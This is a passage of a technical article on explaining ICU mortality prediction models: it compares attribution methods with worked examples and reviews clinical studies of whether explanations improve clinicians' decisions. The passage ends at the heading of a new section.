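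Software often uses a sample of past patients instead of one reference patient. If half of them were on a vasopressor and none had a raised lactate, lactate's contribution is 0.25 (halfway between 0.20 and 0.30) and the vasopressor's is 0.075. The vasopressor's contribution will be smaller at a hospital that takes its sample from a cardiac surgery unit, where vasopressors are common, than at one that uses a general unit.

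The simplest way to fill the gaps is to copy values straight from the reference patients. This can produce records that no patient could have, such as a lactate that jumps between 6 and 1 every other hour, and the model's output for such a record may be meaningless. The alternative is to estimate the missing values from the remaining cells. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) notes that people often call this approach "true to the data" because it keeps the correlations between inputs. However, it can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, just because that input usually accompanies one that the model does use.

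### Gradients, occlusion and attention

Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. It moves all inputs together from the reference to the patient's values in small steps. At each step it measures how steeply the risk responds to each input, and it adds up the results. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, write it for a table of hours and variables. With $x$ as the patient's record, $x'$ as the reference and $F$ as the risk, the attribution for variable $d$ at hour $t$ is

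$$\text{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

To apply this to the example, we need to know the model's output between "no" and "yes". Let $l$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1 for lactate and vasopressor dose, and suppose the risk is $0.05 + 0.10\,l + 0.05\,v + 0.20\,lv$. This gives the four risks in the table above. Lactate's slope rises from 0.10 at the start of the path to 0.30 at the end, so lactate gets the average, 0.20. The same calculation gives the vasopressor 0.15. These match the Shapley values, but only because the formula is so simple. If the last term were $0.20\,l^2v$, the four risks and the Shapley values would be the same, but integrated gradients would give about 0.23 and 0.12. Integrated gradients depend on the model's output for patients with intermediate values, which Shapley values for these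 two inputs don't use.

The method takes little computation, because a few dozen steps are usually enough. It doesn't work on boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

For time series, the usual reference is a table of zeros. Jang and colleagues, some of whom work for AITRICS, the maker of VC-MORS, point out two problems with it. All hours shrink towards zero together, so the pattern over time stays intact along the whole path, and the method never tests what happens when that pattern breaks. The partly shrunk records may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their version keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values and shrinks only the rest.

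Occlusion, the most direct of the methods, removes one input from the complete record and measures how far the risk falls. Our patient's risk falls from 0.40 to 0.10 without lactate and to 0.15 without the vasopressor, so the attributions are 0.30 and 0.25. They add up to 0.55, more than the 0.35 to be explained, because occlusion counts the shared 0.20 twice. The attributions are useful to a doctor who wants to know how much the prediction depends on a single doubtful result, but they can't be read as shares of the 0.35.

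A learned binary mask removes inputs in groups. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of cells whose removal lowers the risk to almost zero, and marks each with a 1. In the example, the risk returns to 0.05 only when both inputs are removed, so both get a 1, and the mask doesn't show which matters more.

Attention weights, the source of the unpopular highlights in Hou and Wang's survey, are part of the network itself rather than computed from its output. RETAIN, an early medical network with such weights, was designed so that they would serve as an explanation. The four risks in the example don't determine the weights, and two networks with the same output for every patient can have different weights. A weight alone also doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

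*GARLIC* (2026) is an intensive care model built on attention between variables. Its importance scores tend to be highest when the predicted risk shifts sharply, especially in patients with the bad outcome. The evidence for this pattern is a case study of four patients, and a score that peaks while risk is rising does not necessarily measure what caused the rise.

| Method | Lactate | Vasopressor | What the numbers measure |
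|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference has neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | Average amount each input adds, over all orders |
| Shapley values, reference on a vasopressor | 0.30 | 0 | The same, compared with a different patient |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 or 0.23 | 0.15 or 0.12 | Response to each input as all move from reference to patient |
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.25 | Fall in risk when one input alone is removed |
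| Learned binary mask | 1 | 1 | Whether the input must go for the risk to vanish |
| Attention weights | undetermined | undetermined | How strongly the network draws on the input internally |

### A risk and a change in risk

Suppose now that the lactate result comes back high at 14:00 and the nurse starts the vasopressor at 15:00. With the original reference, which has neither high lactate nor a vasopressor, the risk at 14:00 is 0.15 and lactate's Shapley value is 0.10. At 15:00 the risk is 0.40 and lactate's value is 0.20. Lactate's contribution has doubled although the lactate result has not changed. A nurse comparing the two charts might look for a new lactate result that doesn't exist.

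For the earlier patient whose risk rose from 21% to 27%, subtracting one chart from the next correctly singled out blood pressure because the other contributions had not changed. Here, however, the inputs interact, and subtraction attributes 0.10 of the rise to lactate and 0.15 to the vasopressor.

The remedy is to use the patient's own state at 14:00 as the reference. Only the vasopressor differs from that state, so it gets the whole 0.25 rise in risk. This answers the clinicians' question of what has changed since the last score, but it doesn't show that the same drug would have raised the risk by only 0.05 in a patient with a normal lactate. A good display would add that 0.20 of the 0.25 depends on the lactate.

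Applying SHAP to the difference between two predictions isn't enough. The Shapley values of a difference equal the difference between the Shapley values, so with the old reference, SHAP again attributes 0.10 to lactate.

Several recent methods are designed for live predictions of this kind. *DeltaSHAP* adapts Shapley values to explain the change between consecutive predictions in patient monitoring. Its attributions have a direction as well as a size, and it is fast enough for real-time use. *Delta-XAI* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) wraps 14 existing attribution methods so that they explain changes too. It found that plain integrated gradients, adapted in this way, can outperform newer methods, and it then added the patient's past observations to the integration path. In our example, a path that begins at the patient's 14:00 state would again attribute 0.25 to the vasopressor and nothing to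 lactate.

*Time Interpret* (2023) describes a software library that includes a similar but distinct method, *temporal integrated gradients*. This method holds all earlier hours fixed and moves only the latest hour, from an uninformative reference to its real values. If the latest hour's column contains an old lactate result as well as a new drug, both can get credit. To explain the change from the previous hour, the method would have to use that hour's values as the reference.

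The predicted risk can also change when no measurement has changed. Elapsed time is one of iMORS's inputs, and a recurrent network updates its summary of the patient every hour, even without new measurements. A display that divides every change in risk among new measurements would then have to attribute these changes to measurements that did not cause them.

### The Los Angeles study

*Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough attempt to attribute an hourly mortality model's predictions to its inputs. It used 9,855 stays of 7,358 patients in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles between 2009 and 2017. About 4% of the stays ended in death. The model has three stacked LSTM layers and 398 input features, which include vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures but no diagnoses. After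 12 hours, its AUROC for death in the unit was 0.93. Two standard paediatric severity scores, PIM2 and PRISM III, reached 0.86 and 0.88 on the same test patients.

The researchers recoded the record before training. The first column records how far the child is from the average patient, and every later column records only the change since the previous hour. A lactate that jumps at 14:00 and stays at the new level appears as a positive number at 14:00 and a zero at 15:00. Because zero means no change, removing a cell amounts to assuming that the variable stayed the same that hour, which is plausible for a patient.

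They applied two methods to the trained model. One was the learned binary mask, which they introduced in this paper. Here, the mask has to bring the predicted risk close to zero at every hour of the stay. It removes each cell entirely or not at all, because many inputs, such as "chest X-ray taken", can't be meaningfully halved.

The other method was KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. In their setup, it subtracts the risk the model would have given had nothing new happened in a given hour from the risk at that hour, then divides the difference among the hour's changes. It therefore comes closer to explaining a change in risk than the level of risk. At 15:00 in our example, it would attribute the difference to the vasopressor and not the lactate, provided the network's risk would otherwise have stayed at 0.15.

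Their own illustration doesn't fit this description. They imagine a risk of 0.45 against a background of 0.15, and attribute 0.25 to a fall in heart rate, −0.15 to a rise in blood pressure, and 0.20 to an adrenaline dose that stayed the same. But an unchanged dose is a zero in the recoded table, and removing it replaces a zero with a zero, so its Shapley value must be zero. Yet the paper reports that KernelSHAP gave weight to drugs whose dose hadn't changed for long periods. Either the reference was not quite what the text describes, or some of these attributions are approximation errors, which Ho and colleagues suspect caused some of the other differences between their two methods.

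To see what the methods show when risk changes sharply, the researchers chose two children from the test set who died. Each child's predicted risk rose steeply once, from low to high in about 15 hours. The first was a baby boy with pneumonia and severe lung failure from whooping cough. As his risk rose, the leading features included exhaled carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation, breathing rate, temperature and five blood gas measurements. The second was a three-year-old girl with lung failure and continuous seizures from a bleed inside the skull. For her, pressure inside the skull ranked third, the pressure driving blood through the brain ranked fifth, and the breathing measurements ranked slightly lower.

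These lists match the diagnoses, which the model never received. The match is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. The children were chosen because their curves were simple. The methods also spread the rises over 177 features for the boy and 188 for the girl, nearly half of the model's inputs, which gave a doctor many chances to find the expected names near the top. Finally, the researchers ranked features by their average absolute attribution over the 15 hours, so a feature that held the risk down throughout the rise would appear in the chart as a main contributor to it.

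Over all 2,008 test stays, the masks and KernelSHAP shared 39 of their top 50 features. They disagreed mainly about inputs that rarely change. KernelSHAP's top 50 contained ten drugs and the masks' contained four, because deleting a value that is already zero does not improve a mask. The masks also rarely selected age, because it differs from the average in the first column and then grows by only one hour per hour.

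The ranking of inputs depended as much on the period chosen as on the method. Drugs and procedures were among the important contributors when risk rose steeply, but averaged over whole stays they contributed little compared with vital signs. Most children survive and are stable for most of their time in the unit, so an average over the whole stay mainly describes stable hours. A hospital that receives a ranking over all hours from its supplier therefore learns little about which inputs matter in the hours when alerts occur.

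The masks are also hard to use live because the algorithm fits one mask to the whole stay. A 1 at 14:00 may therefore reflect the effect of that change on the risk at 20:00, which is still in the future at 14:00. A bedside version would have to fit a new mask from scratch every hour. On the hardware of the time, masking a typical stay took 4.6 minutes and KernelSHAP took just under one minute, while the predictions themselves took about a tenth of a second.

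Ho and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They didn't check how stable the attributions are, and a tiny change in an input could flip a mask cell from 0 to 1. They set some of the mask's parameters by looking at the results. They also judged the attributions only on plausibility, meaning whether they made clinical sense.

### Old values and missing tests

The recoding in Los Angeles dealt with a problem that most hourly models still have. Suppose the laboratory measures lactate at 14:00 and the software carries the value forward to 15:00. The 15:00 prediction then has two lactate cells containing the same number, and it is unclear how to divide lactate's 0.20 between them.

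If the model depends only on the newest column, the whole 0.20 goes to 15:00, when nobody took blood. If the model uses the average of the two hours, each cell gets 0.10. If the table contains changes, as in Los Angeles, the whole 0.20 goes to 14:00. A clinician could therefore see the peak in different places for the same blood test and the same prediction. A time-step attribution on a carried-forward value shows which column of the table the model used, which may have little to do with when the patient got worse. A simple precaution would be to treat a result and all its copies as one player and display their combined attribution at the time of the blood test.

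Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to their circulatory failure model and examined the results for two patients. The methods based on gradients and SHAP assigned nearly all the attribution to the current time step and almost none to earlier hours. The maps also changed considerably from one five-minute step to the next, though the patients were in circulatory failure throughout. Yadav and Subbian regard both results as failures of the methods.

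The blank hours may be partly accurate, because when a table carries values forward, its newest column already contains the latest known value of every variable, and a model may need little else. The jumps appeared at steps when the patients were already in failure. The model was presumably never trained on such steps, since its task is to predict failure in patients who are not yet in it. Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks with a constraint that keeps the map smooth over time. Smooth maps are easier to read, but the constraint would also hide any real erratic behavior in the model.

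Anokhina and colleagues also found credit concentrated on the last visit in one of their two networks when they filled removed cells with values from other patients' records. When they instead used values that were likely given the rest of the record, the earlier visits got more credit. This does not necessarily mean that the network used those visits, because the second method shares credit among correlated cells. On simulated data with known answers, the second method roughly halved the error for one network and doubled it for the other, compared with the first.

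The Los Angeles model uses the average value for a test until the first result arrives. If a child has had high lactate since admission but is first tested at 14:00, the record shows a rise from average to high at 14:00, and so will the attribution. The girl's skull pressure calls for similar caution because only patients with a pressure probe have such readings. The first reading can look like a sudden change in the patient when only the monitoring has changed.

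If a model also takes in the table that marks which values were measured, lactate has two attributions, one for its value and one for the fact that the test was ordered. The second may reflect a doctor's suspicion more than the lactate level in the patient's blood. If the display adds the two together under "lactate", a clinician can't tell them apart. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at marker values between 0 and 1, which match no real record because a test is either done or not.

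### Vital signs and notes together

Some newer models also use the notes that doctors and nurses write. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) combines an LSTM for 17 clinical variables, mostly vital signs, with a language model for the notes. The system makes a single prediction, after 48 hours, of death in hospital, so it isn't an hourly model, but an hourly model could copy the structure of its explanation.

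Each of the two branches produces its own risk. A logistic regression then converts the two risks to log-odds, $z_1$ and $z_2$, puts them on a common scale and adds them with fixed weights:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$$

This last step is a plain sum, so each branch's contribution is $w_i z_i$, with no need to average over orders. The display shows these contributions as percentages. In the median patient, the notes account for about 37% and the vital signs for 63%. The AUROC was 0.891 for the notes and vital signs together, 0.876 for the notes alone and 0.855 for the vital signs alone.

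The percentages omit the sign of each contribution. If the notes contribute +1.2 and the vital signs +0.8, the shares are 60% and 40%. If the vital signs contribute −0.8 instead, the shares are the same, although the two branches now move the predicted risk in opposite directions. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore add a useful label for agreement or conflict. The branches conflicted in 16% of the test patients, and 28% of those patients died, compared with 4% of the patients whom both branches placed at low risk. In most of the conflicts, the notes indicated a high risk and the vital signs a low one.

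Integrated gradients shows which hours or words mattered within each branch. These attributions can't be combined directly with the shares, because they divide each branch's probability while the shares divide the combined log-odds. Attributions of 0.02 for a low blood pressure and 0.02 for a phrase in the notes therefore do not represent equal contributions to the final risk. Applying integrated gradients to each branch's log-odds and multiplying by the branch's weight could fix this.

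The reference for the vital signs is again a table of zeros, meant to represent the absence of measurements. But the software fills in each missing measurement with a normal value, such as 86 for heart rate, and then rescales each variable so that zero is the average. If the normal value for acidity (pH) differs from the average, a pH that nobody measured will differ from the reference and can appear on the chart as a reassuring finding.

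For the notes, the display joins fragments into whole words, keeps "denies pain" together so that "pain" doesn't appear alone, and hides most common words such as "of" and "with". These words annoyed the clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey. Hiding them makes the explanation look more sensible, but the model still receives them, and clinicians can no longer see whether a prediction depends on them.

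## Do clinicians decide better when they see the attributions?

Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, published an attribution chart that shows every cell of a patient's record. They trained recurrent networks on three American intensive care databases, using seven vital signs and 16 laboratory results from a 48-hour window. The best network had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91 for death in the unit. On the chart, each variable has a row of boxes with the values printed in them. According to SHAP, the values in red boxes raised the predicted risk and those in blue boxes lowered it. Vital signs have one box an hour and laboratory results have one every eight hours, for a total of 432 boxes.

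### A risk of 0.86

One of the two example charts explains a predicted risk of 0.86 for a patient who died. Forty hours before death, four blood results rose: bilirubin and urea nitrogen (which build up when the liver and kidneys fail), the white cell count, and a measure of how slowly the blood clots. Glucose rose 16 hours before death. In the last four hours, the heart rate rose while blood pressure and oxygen saturation fell. A doctor would probably read this as an infection or organ failure that ended in circulatory collapse, which fits a high risk of death.

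The times on the chart are approximate because laboratory results are pooled in eight-hour blocks. The rise "at 40 hours" could have happened at any point in its block. The researchers also carried old results forward to fill gaps. A test that nobody ordered appears as −1, which can receive an attribution like any other value.

Nor does 0.86 mean an 86% chance of dying. About 14% of the patients in the Boston databases died in the unit, and 8% of those in the multi-hospital one. For training, the researchers repeated the records of patients who died until deaths made up half the sample. A network that is well calibrated on such a sample will overstate the risk for real patients. With $\pi$ as the real death rate, the correction is

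$$\text{odds}_{\text{real}} = \text{odds}_{\text{model}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A predicted risk of 0.86 corresponds to odds of about 6.1. The corrected risk is about 50% at a death rate of 14%, and about 35% at 8%. These figures are only estimates because the paper reports no calibration. Its positive predictive value of 0.88 in the older Boston database is also inflated. With the reported sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.90, about half of the tested patients would have to have died to produce that value. At the real death rate, it would be just over 0.5.

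Finally, the prediction came too late to be useful. By the paper's definition, the 48-hour window ends at the last measurement before death, so the network's inputs included the final collapse, although the text describes the prediction as made 48 hours before death. A doctor looking at the screen 12 hours earlier would have seen the blood results and the glucose, and presumably a lower risk. The researchers also ran a version with an 8-hour window repeatedly through each stay. Among patients who died, the typical risk passed 50% only 8 hours before death in the multi-hospital database and 4 hours before death in the Boston databases.

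The researchers write that clinical staff can easily interpret the chart, but they did not test it on any.

### What the chart could be used for

The chart is most useful for finding a wrong input, such as an oxygen saturation reading from a probe that has slipped off the finger. In this patient, heart rate and blood pressure changed in the same hours, so a slipped probe is unlikely.

A prediction can also be wrong when every input is correct, and the chart may then look normal. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. For example, low blood pressure could be the top contributor both for a patient who dies that night and for one who recovers by morning.

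The red box for white cells shouldn't make a doctor who already suspects an infection much more confident, even if it is reassuring, because the doctor's suspicion and the model's prediction are based on the same blood test. The predicted risk may add some information, since it also draws on data from thousands of earlier patients.

Noticing something everyone has overlooked would be more valuable. In the second example chart, a large rise in creatinine stands out, although creatinine was among the least influential variables across all patients. A doctor who was concentrating on the blood pressure might have missed it. But an attribution marks whatever moved the prediction, and most red boxes will mark findings the staff already know about. None of the experiments described below measured how often clinicians find something new this way.

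### What moves the prediction and what would help the patient

Clinicians might also use the chart to choose a treatment, but an attribution can't support that choice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are in shock, and only those 200 have a high lactate. The death rate is 40% among the patients in shock and 5% among the others. A model that receives only lactate will learn to predict a 40% risk of death when lactate is high and 5% when it is normal. With normal lactate as the baseline, a high lactate gets an attribution of 35 percentage points.

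A drug that removed lactate from the blood without treating the shock would lower the predicted risk to 5%, but 40% of the patients would still die. A drug that cured the shock but left the lactate high for a few hours would save lives while the prediction stayed at 40%. The attribution is correct in both cases because it describes the model, not the effect of a treatment.

Acting on a real model's attribution could harm a patient. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) built a model of the near-term risk that a patient will need a breathing tube. Its most influential input was the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing. Staff turn up the oxygen when a patient's lungs are failing, so a high setting goes with a high risk. Turning it down would be as useless a treatment as cancelling the priest's visit in the example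 from Abgrall and colleagues. It would probably lower the predicted risk, but the patient would get less oxygen.

Na Pattalung and colleagues write that SHAP provides a "causal explanation" of the network's decision. That is defensible as a description of the program, since changing an input changes the output, but a clinician could easily take it as a statement about the patient. The network's inputs don't even include drugs or ventilator settings. Evidence about treatments has to come from clinical trials or other studies designed to estimate a treatment's effect.

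Some useful actions don't depend on such evidence. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for doctors, lists reassessment at the bedside, calling for senior help, further tests and transfer as decisions a tool might be meant to change. A red box for glucose is a reasonable prompt to repeat the test or look for an infection, but it is not in itself a reason to give insulin.

### Trust, agreement and correctness

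An explanation can increase clinicians' trust in a model, make them more likely to follow it, or help them decide correctly more often. Studies often measure trust or agreement with the model, but patients benefit only from correct decisions.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The doctor switches to the model's answer in 40 cases without an explanation and in 60 with one. In both conditions, the doctor is as likely to switch when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right in 70 of the 100 cases, the 20 extra switches correct 14 decisions and make 6 wrong; if it is right in only 30, they correct 6 and make 14 wrong. The explanation makes the doctor follow the model more often, but doesn't help the doctor tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it did, the doctor would switch more often when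 the model is right and less often when it is wrong.

Clinicians don't necessarily use explanations to judge the output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 Australian intensive care clinicians saw correct warnings of deterioration, each with explanations from two attribution methods. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors did. The participants were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. At the bedside, however, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is accurate, and the explanation is supposed to help them find out.

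### Drug doses in sepsis

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive care doctors on written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor for the next hour. Depending on the case, the screen showed one of four things:

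- only the patient's data
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and a dose suggested by a program called the AI Clinician
- the data and the suggested dose with an explanation

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose unaided, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors took roughly 80 seconds a case in every condition.

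So the explanation did not make the program more influential. The study can't show whether it made the prescriptions better or worse, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients.

It was also a weak explanation. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The screen listed the five patient measurements closest to the group's average, so an ordinary sodium level could head the list. The list partly explained why the patient belonged to the group, but not why that group should get that dose. Several doctors said the variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

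Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained suggestions. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys like Hou and Wang's, in which clinicians reported whether an explanation raised their confidence.

### Deliberately dangerous advice

The same group, at Imperial College London, next ran a more realistic test with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated unit, which had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, chose the doses, and then saw a recommendation on a large screen. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

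Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice also counts cases in which the physician would have let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead unless someone more senior had intervened.

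Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the program rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, how that dose would change short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past cases. Only the predicted change in mortality addresses the effect of a treatment, and it was fictitious, as were the recommendations.

Nineteen of the physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that these physicians made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the whole screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The individual explanations received an average of 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and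 75 in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. The physicians also did not look back at the monitor or the patient's chart more often when the advice was unsafe. They had just worked out their own doses, and probably recognised the dangerous recommendations by comparing them with those doses.

The researchers conclude that explanations are questionable protection against bad advice. Their experiment is a poor test of this, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so studying them more closely would not have helped a physician spot the error. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the 83% would have been higher or lower without them.

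### A biased model with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the study most directly relevant to whether clinicians decide correctly. It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In half of the cases with predictions, the model was deliberately biased.

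Without any model, the clinicians' judgements were correct 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. These particular explanations are therefore unlikely to undo most of the loss in accuracy, though the study doesn't show that explanations are useless against bias.

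Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation, a heatmap laid over the chest X-ray, highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect low bone density with old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

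### Other medical tasks

Several other studies that measured correctness found little or no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and a little practice could account for it because the three conditions came in a fixed order.

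Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked clinicians to choose antidepressants after seeing correct or incorrect recommendations. Five specialists had decided beforehand which drugs were good and bad choices for each patient. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not protect the clinicians from the incorrect recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment outside medicine by Shafti and colleagues, where people followed a program more when it gave an explanation, and a poor explanation had as much effect as a good one. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

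Some results are more favourable. Gaube and colleagues, also cited by the Imperial College group, found that correct advice accompanied by an explanation made doctors who weren't specialists in reading X-rays more accurate, but not specialists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a gain in accuracy. But clinicians in that study recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients without strep throat when they saw which features had contributed to a prediction, compared with 45% when they saw the program's overall performance instead and 30% when they used the Centor score, an older checklist. The AI displays did not differ reliably on this measure, so the additional testing can't be attributed to the feature contributions in particular.

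| Study | Task | What it measured | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Drug doses in sepsis | Agreement | None found |
| Festor and colleagues | Drug doses in sepsis, simulated unit | Rejection of dangerous advice | Unknown, as everyone saw explanations |
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Cause of respiratory failure | Correctness | 1.5 points higher, interval for this difference not given |
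| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Cause of respiratory failure | Correctness | 2.3 points higher, not significant |
| Neurosurgeons in the imaging review | Brain scans | Correctness | 0.8 points higher, not significant |
| Xian and colleagues | Risk of needing a breathing tube | Understanding and preference | Unknown, as everyone saw explanations |

### How far this applies to a mortality score

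None of these experiments used a mortality score. The sepsis studies come closest, because the participants were intensive care doctors working from the same kind of data. But a doctor can accept or reject a recommended dose, while a mortality score doesn't recommend anything. A doctor may respond to the score by examining the patient, changing the treatment, talking to the family or doing nothing. Judging whether the response was correct is also harder. If a patient with a predicted risk of 30% survives, neither the model nor a doctor who ignored it was necessarily wrong.

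The high rejection rate in the simulation probably doesn't carry over to mortality alerts. Those physicians had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the recommendation, and the dangerous doses were extreme. A mortality alert may concern a patient the doctor hasn't seen for hours. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin problems in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice.

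Jabbour's finding that a biased model worsens clinicians' own judgement probably holds for mortality scores too. The weak performance of the heatmaps may not carry over, because a mortality chart would print the word "age" instead of shading a bone. But old age does raise the risk of death, so a model that gave age far too much weight would still produce a reasonable-looking chart, and a clinician would have more trouble spotting the bias than in a diagnosis of pneumonia.

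### Were the displays simply poor?

Supporters of explanations can fairly object that most of the negative findings come from poor displays. The sepsis doctors saw a list of measurements on which the patient was typical, and Jabbour's clinicians had to interpret X-rays with shaded bones. Neither display is much like a chart of named variables over time, so a better display might well give better results.

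Xian and colleagues designed three such displays for their intubation model, all based on SHAP. The first was a force plot, adapted to show several hours, of how contributions raise or lower the risk from a starting value. The second was a bar chart over time, and the third was a heatmap that combines the recorded values with their attributions. In a test with 206 clinicians recruited through an online survey platform, about 55% preferred the heatmap, which also got the highest ratings for usefulness.

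Clinicians also understood the heatmap least well, answering 76% of the comprehension questions about it correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart. Practice might close the gap, since the participants saw each display only briefly. Still, the heatmap they preferred has the same basic design as the 2021 mortality chart, and it had far fewer than 432 boxes because Xian's model used only ten variables over a few hours.

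The survey participants made no clinical decisions, so the results can't answer the objection. Jung and colleagues also left to later experiments the question of how their layered screens for ventilator settings affect decisions and trust. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that explanations readers can verify help them check the evidence on chest X-rays. This is encouraging for a mortality chart, where a nurse can compare a printed blood pressure with the monitor. However, checking the evidence doesn't ensure the right conclusion, because the prediction can be wrong even when the blood pressure is accurate.

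A clearer display could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) includes a good control for this. Doctors first chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the program's dose, and then an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers had shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. If doctors do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. The study's measure of benefit is less suitable, because it combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence in it. A trial of a mortality display would need to report the two separately, since a doctor who becomes more confident in the same wrong decision has not benefited.

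## Do the attributions describe what the model does?

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what clinicians expect, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Clinicians can judge plausibility by reading the chart, but judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without making medical sense, and vice versa. Deasy and colleagues found that a priest's visit strongly predicted death in their model, an explanation that was medically absurd but, as far as anyone knows, faithful. The reasons GPT-4 wrote for Hou and Wang's survey made medical sense, but GPT-4 had no access to the mortality model. A hospital learns more from the first explanation, because a faithful explanation of a bad model shows that something is wrong with it.

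### Agreement with known biomarkers

Yilmaz Başer, Evran and Cifci (2025), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, treat a plausible explanation as evidence that the model is sound. Their model predicts death in hospital for patients with sepsis, once, on admission to intensive care. Across all patients, SHAP gave the largest average attributions to three inputs:

- the ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein that falls in severe illness), at 0.32
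- qSOFA, a short bedside score for suspected sepsis, at 0.15
- the ratio of procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, to white cells, at 0.12

The researchers write that these findings match established biomarkers and triage criteria, which in their view supports the "clinical validity" of what the model has learned.

Much of this match comes from how the inputs were chosen. The two ratios are among four that the researchers calculated and added to the inputs because earlier work had linked them to organ failure and death in sepsis. The third input, qSOFA, is itself a triage criterion. Few vital signs, blood results or severity scores would look absurd at the top of the list, so even a random ranking would seem fairly reasonable.

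This ranking, like those in the Los Angeles study, doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a model that wrongly predicted a lower risk when the ratio was high could produce the same 0.32.

One of the paper's example patients had a predicted risk of 0.84 and died within 48 hours. The researchers describe this as validating both the prediction and its attribution. The death supports the high prediction but not the way SHAP divided the 0.84, because the patient would still have died if SHAP had credited all of it to sodium.

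Disagreement with medical knowledge is more informative than agreement. If an attribution chart ranks bed number as the most important input, either the model or the explanation is faulty, and someone should find out which.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

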